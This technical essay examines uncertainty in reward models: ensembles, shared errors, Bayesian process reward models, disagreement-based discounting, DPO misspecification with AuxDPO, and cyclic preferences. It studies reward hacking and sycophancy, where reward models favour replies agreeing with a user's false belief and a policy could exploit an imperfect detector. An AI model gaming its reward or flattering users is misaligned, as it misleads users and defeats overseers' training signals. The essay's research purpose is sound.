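A standard reward model is a single estimate, and the simplest way to represent uncertainty about it is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a synthetic setting. A much larger reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people, so they could measure the "true" reward. Scoring answers conservatively with an ensemble eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling and improved results by up to 70 per cent. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the ensemble usually beat a single reward model, but eliminating over-optimisation also required a suitable KL penalty.

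The members of these ensembles were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, which saves computation. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained from scratch with its own random seed, according to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). To save computation, Ahmed and colleagues instead used members that share one network but have separate final layers, and took the lowest score as the reward. This is worst-case planning over a small sample of reward functions, all of which use the same features.

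### An error that every member makes

Suppose each ensemble member's error on some answer is b + e, where b is the same for all members and e varies independently between them. The spread of the scores shows how large e is but gives no information about b.

For example, suppose e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and b is 3, so that every member overrates the answer by about 3. The average of five members is then also about 3 too high. The lowest of the five scores is on average 2.4 too high, and the lowest of 50 would be 1.9 too high. It would take several hundred million members to bring the lowest score down to the right value.

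A shared error can come from the comparisons. If the correct answers in the data also tend to be longer, every member of the ensemble can learn to reward length, just as the robot at the table learned to avoid the laptop. Separate pretraining gives the members different features, but they still learn from the same comparisons.

Raters may also prefer replies they shouldn't, such as ones that agree with a user's mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The share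 of prompts that favoured agreement was similar for reward models with different architectures, so combining different designs would not necessarily remove the problem.

Even if the Bradley-Terry model described these raters perfectly, the reward inferred from their choices would favor being agreeable as well as being correct. The models in an ensemble would converge on this reward and show no disagreement. The mistake is in the human model, which assumes that raters choose what users need.

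### Bayesian reward models

Two methods from 2026 replace the plain ensemble with something closer to a posterior.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use an ensemble of models that score each step of a solution by the probability that it leads to a correct answer. They treat the ensemble members as a finite set of hypotheses with equal priors. To test the members on a step, they have a language model complete the solution N times from that point. If K completions are correct, a member that predicted success with probability r gets a likelihood proportional to r^K (1 − r)^(N−K). A second network learns to predict the resulting weights for new steps that have no success counts.

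Suppose three members assign a step success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and 3 of 16 completions succeed. The third member gets more than 99 per cent of the weight because the weight again goes to the closest candidate, even though all three are wrong. The final score, a weighted average, is therefore about 0.7, although the observed success rate is 0.19.

Qiao and colleagues also identify an error that all members of the ensemble share. The completions used for training often come from a strong model, while a weaker one uses the scores later, so every member learns the strong model's chances of reaching a correct answer. When the researchers had a weak model complete the solutions, the predictions were too high on average, especially on an unfamiliar set of problems. Their remedy is a second update that shifts weight towards the members with the lowest scores. The designer sets how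 far the weight shifts, and the resulting score can never fall below that of the lowest member. They report more accurate scores and better final answers on several reasoning benchmarks. They could find the shared error because the final answers can be checked against an answer key, which comparisons of taste or helpfulness don't have.

The other method, in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), keeps a distribution over the probability that someone prefers one given answer to another. The reward model outputs a score and a confidence for each answer. The scores set the centre of the distribution through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the confidences set its width. The model also takes up to 16 example comparisons as input, which show which standard to apply. With more examples, its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5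 to 70.8 per cent.

The training loss balances fit to the observed choice against distance from a uniform prior, and the prior has less influence as the number of examples, n, grows. At the standard setting, a theorem by Hong, Tang and Wang puts the distribution's ideal centre at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.67 for one example and 0.94 for 16. The ideal width also depends only on n. The loss in effect counts one observed choice n times, which is tempering with a learning rate of n. Hong, Tang and Wang use the theorem to show that the model can't become infinitely confident. The theorem also implies that, at the optimum, confidence does not indicate whether a comparison is unusual or whether the network's features describe it. A real network won't reach the optimum for every comparison, so its confidence may vary in more useful ways. Even then, a distribution over one probability does not give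 a planner a set of reward functions to be cautious about.

### Can disagreement stand in for error?

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, by Singha (2026), states openly an assumption that many of these methods make. Let R̂ be the learned reward and R\* the true one. Let σ_m be the disagreement among the members of an ensemble, and σ_h the disagreement among human annotators. The paper assumes that

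average |R̂ − R\*| ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h),

where f rises with both kinds of disagreement. If f were a large constant plus a small increase, the inequality would nearly always hold and be useless. It has content only if f is small when everyone agrees.

That is plausible when errors come from a lack of data. Members trained on few examples of a situation extrapolate from them in different ways, and annotators give different scores to cases they find ambiguous. But with a shared error b, σ_m shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If the annotators are all fooled by the same trick, σ_h is also zero while the error is still b.

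Singha's method divides an action's estimated value μ by a factor that grows with disagreement. At the settings in the paper, the score is

J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h).

Singha tested the method on gridworlds and simulated walking robots, not on language models. In the smallest gridworld, a trap gives a reward of 4 and the goal gives a reward of 10, but the true objective penalises the trap. The ensemble consists of five value estimates, and three simulated annotators score each square.

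| What the agent used | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for ensemble disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty without acting on it barely helped. The ensemble alone was not enough either. Singha attributes this to "spurious agreement", in which the ensemble's members can all come to treat a deceptive reward as reliable. Annotator disagreement at the trap stayed at about 1.25 throughout training, enough to reduce a value of 4 to 1.8 even when the ensemble fully agrees.

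The simulation guarantees this disagreement. One annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators are least reliable where the reward is wrong. The experiment therefore builds in the assumption it is meant to test. According to the paper's appendix, all three annotators' scores are centred on the true reward, so averaging enough of them would have exposed the trap. If all three had mistakenly scored the trap at 4, the ensemble would have agreed and the discount would have vanished. Violations stayed close to zero when Singha added random noise of up to 30 per cent to the annotations, but such noise makes annotators disagree, unlike a bias they all share. The paper lists real human biases among the factors it has not tested.

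The agent may also have missed the goal because it avoided the trap. Its true return was −4.0, the total for 40 steps at −0.1 each with no other reward or penalty. (The paper gives the gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but the returns it reports, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.) As in Lavaland, a count of bad squares doesn't measure how much the agent gave up to avoid them.

This formula is also difficult to use with a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores have no fixed zero. Suppose one answer scores 4 with a total disagreement of 1, and another scores 3 with none. After the discount they score 2 and 3, so the second ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from both original scores doesn't change any predicted preferences, but the discounted scores become −3 and −7, so the first ranks higher. Dividing a negative number by a larger factor makes it less negative, so the discount now favours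 the uncertain answer. A designer would have to choose a reference point before applying the discount, as in inverse reward design.

### A policy that doubles as a reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It relies on a formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the best one is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ), where π_ref is the original model. Solving for the reward gives

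r(x, y) = τ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison, so every policy π implies a reward function. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and looks for the policy that makes the raters' choices most probable.

A real language model can't produce every distribution over answers, because it has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of a prompt and an answer. The rewards it can imply therefore form a much smaller set, and the true reward is usually outside it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited data DPO picks the implied reward r that minimises

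Σ n(x, y, y′) D( P\*(y preferred to y′) ‖ P_r(y preferred to y′) ).

Here n is the number of comparisons between y and y′ in the data, P\* is the true probability, and P_r is the probability predicted by r. This is the KL projection from the earlier theorems, with each pair weighted by n.

Their example has a single prompt and three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The original model has θ = 0, which makes the answers equally likely. Changing θ makes one of A and B more likely relative to C and the other less likely, so every reward the policy can imply has the form (α, −α, 0), with α = τθ.

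The best-fitting α is 1 for comparisons between A and C, −0.5 for those between A and B, and −2 for those between B and C. The results below are for τ = 1, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs.

| Comparisons between A and C | α | Probability of B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| 65% | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 16% | 1.87 |

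In the bottom row, DPO has made the best answer the least likely, and the policy is worse than the one it started from. This happens with unlimited data and raters who make no mistakes beyond those the Bradley-Terry model allows for. If an accurate reward model had been trained first and then used for reinforcement learning, the same limited policy would have given B a probability of 66 per cent and earned an average reward of 2.42. The reward model can represent all three values, and reinforcement learning then optimises over the policies that the limited class can represent.

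DPO produces one policy and no posterior, but a Bayesian learner with the same set of implied rewards would converge on the same reward. When 90 per cent of the comparisons are between A and C, α = 0.60 gains 0.17 nats per comparison over α = −0.5, which would favour B. After 100 comparisons, the odds typically favour α = 0.60 by about 18 million to one. So neither the posterior's width nor disagreement within an ensemble of such policies would reveal the problem. Sorting the comparisons by pair would reveal it, because raters choose B over A 73 per cent of the time and the fitted reward predicts 23 per cent. This check is harder with real data, where a given pair of answers often appears only once.

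### Freeing the reward from the policy

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, uses the fact that near the original model, the reinforcement learning stage responds to only part of the reward. In the example, it responds to the difference between A and B. Adding the same amount to both, or any amount to C, leaves the best small step unchanged. AuxDPO therefore gives the learner extra numbers δ that can change the reward in these directions only. The true reward then fits exactly:

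(2, 3, 1) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

Because this reward fits every comparison, the mix of pairs no longer matters. After training, the learner discards δ and keeps the policy with α = −0.5. At τ = 1, this policy gives B a probability of 51 per cent and earns 2.20 on average. This is below 2.42 because the argument is exact only in the limit of large τ, where the policy stays close to the original.

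For a real language model, AuxDPO adds one number per answer in the training data, and a penalty keeps these numbers roughly within the allowed directions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general set of AI-labelled comparisons, and tested it on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before fine-tuning, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO in all their tests of whether three different models ranked the better answer first, though another variant of DPO beat AuxDPO in one test. The theory predicts these gains, but they don't confirm its explanation, because the extra numbers could also help by absorbing noisy labels, and nobody measured how far the true reward was from the ones these models could imply.

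### Preferences that run in a circle

A reward model that can give every answer any score can still be misspecified, because the Bradley-Terry model itself may be wrong. Shapira and colleagues show how this can affect a comparison between answers that agree with a user's mistake and answers that correct it. They consider all pairs with one answer of each kind and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this average equals the gap between the two groups' mean rewards. They also give a counterexample in which the model doesn't hold and the group favored by the average log-odds doesn't get the higher mean reward.

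For example, suppose one answer corrects the user and three agree, one of them with crude flattery, and raters compare all pairs equally often. The correction beats the flattery 99 per cent of the time. The flattery beats each of the other two agreeing answers 76 per cent of the time. Those two are equally good, and each beats the correction 80 per cent of the time, so the preferences form a cycle.

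The average log-odds favour the correction by 0.61, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three agreeing answers almost the same reward and puts the correction about 0.15 below them. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the fit matches each answer's share of wins, and the correction wins only 46 per cent of its comparisons. The average log-odds still favour the correction because one overwhelming win raises them much more than it raises the share of wins. A language model trained on this reward would correct the user less often than before.

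Shapira and colleagues also bound the effect of a poor fit. If all the probabilities, real and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average for pairs with one answer of each kind, then the gap in mean reward differs from the average log-odds by at most ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 20 and 80 per cent and an average error of two percentage points, the bound is 0.125. In the circular example the bound is about 35, because one probability is 99 per cent and the fit is poor.

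They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that, of the policies that endorse such beliefs no more often than the original model, the right penalty yields the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. They have not tested the penalty in training. It requires a detector for agreement, so someone must already have identified agreement as the feature to correct for. They also warn that a model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.
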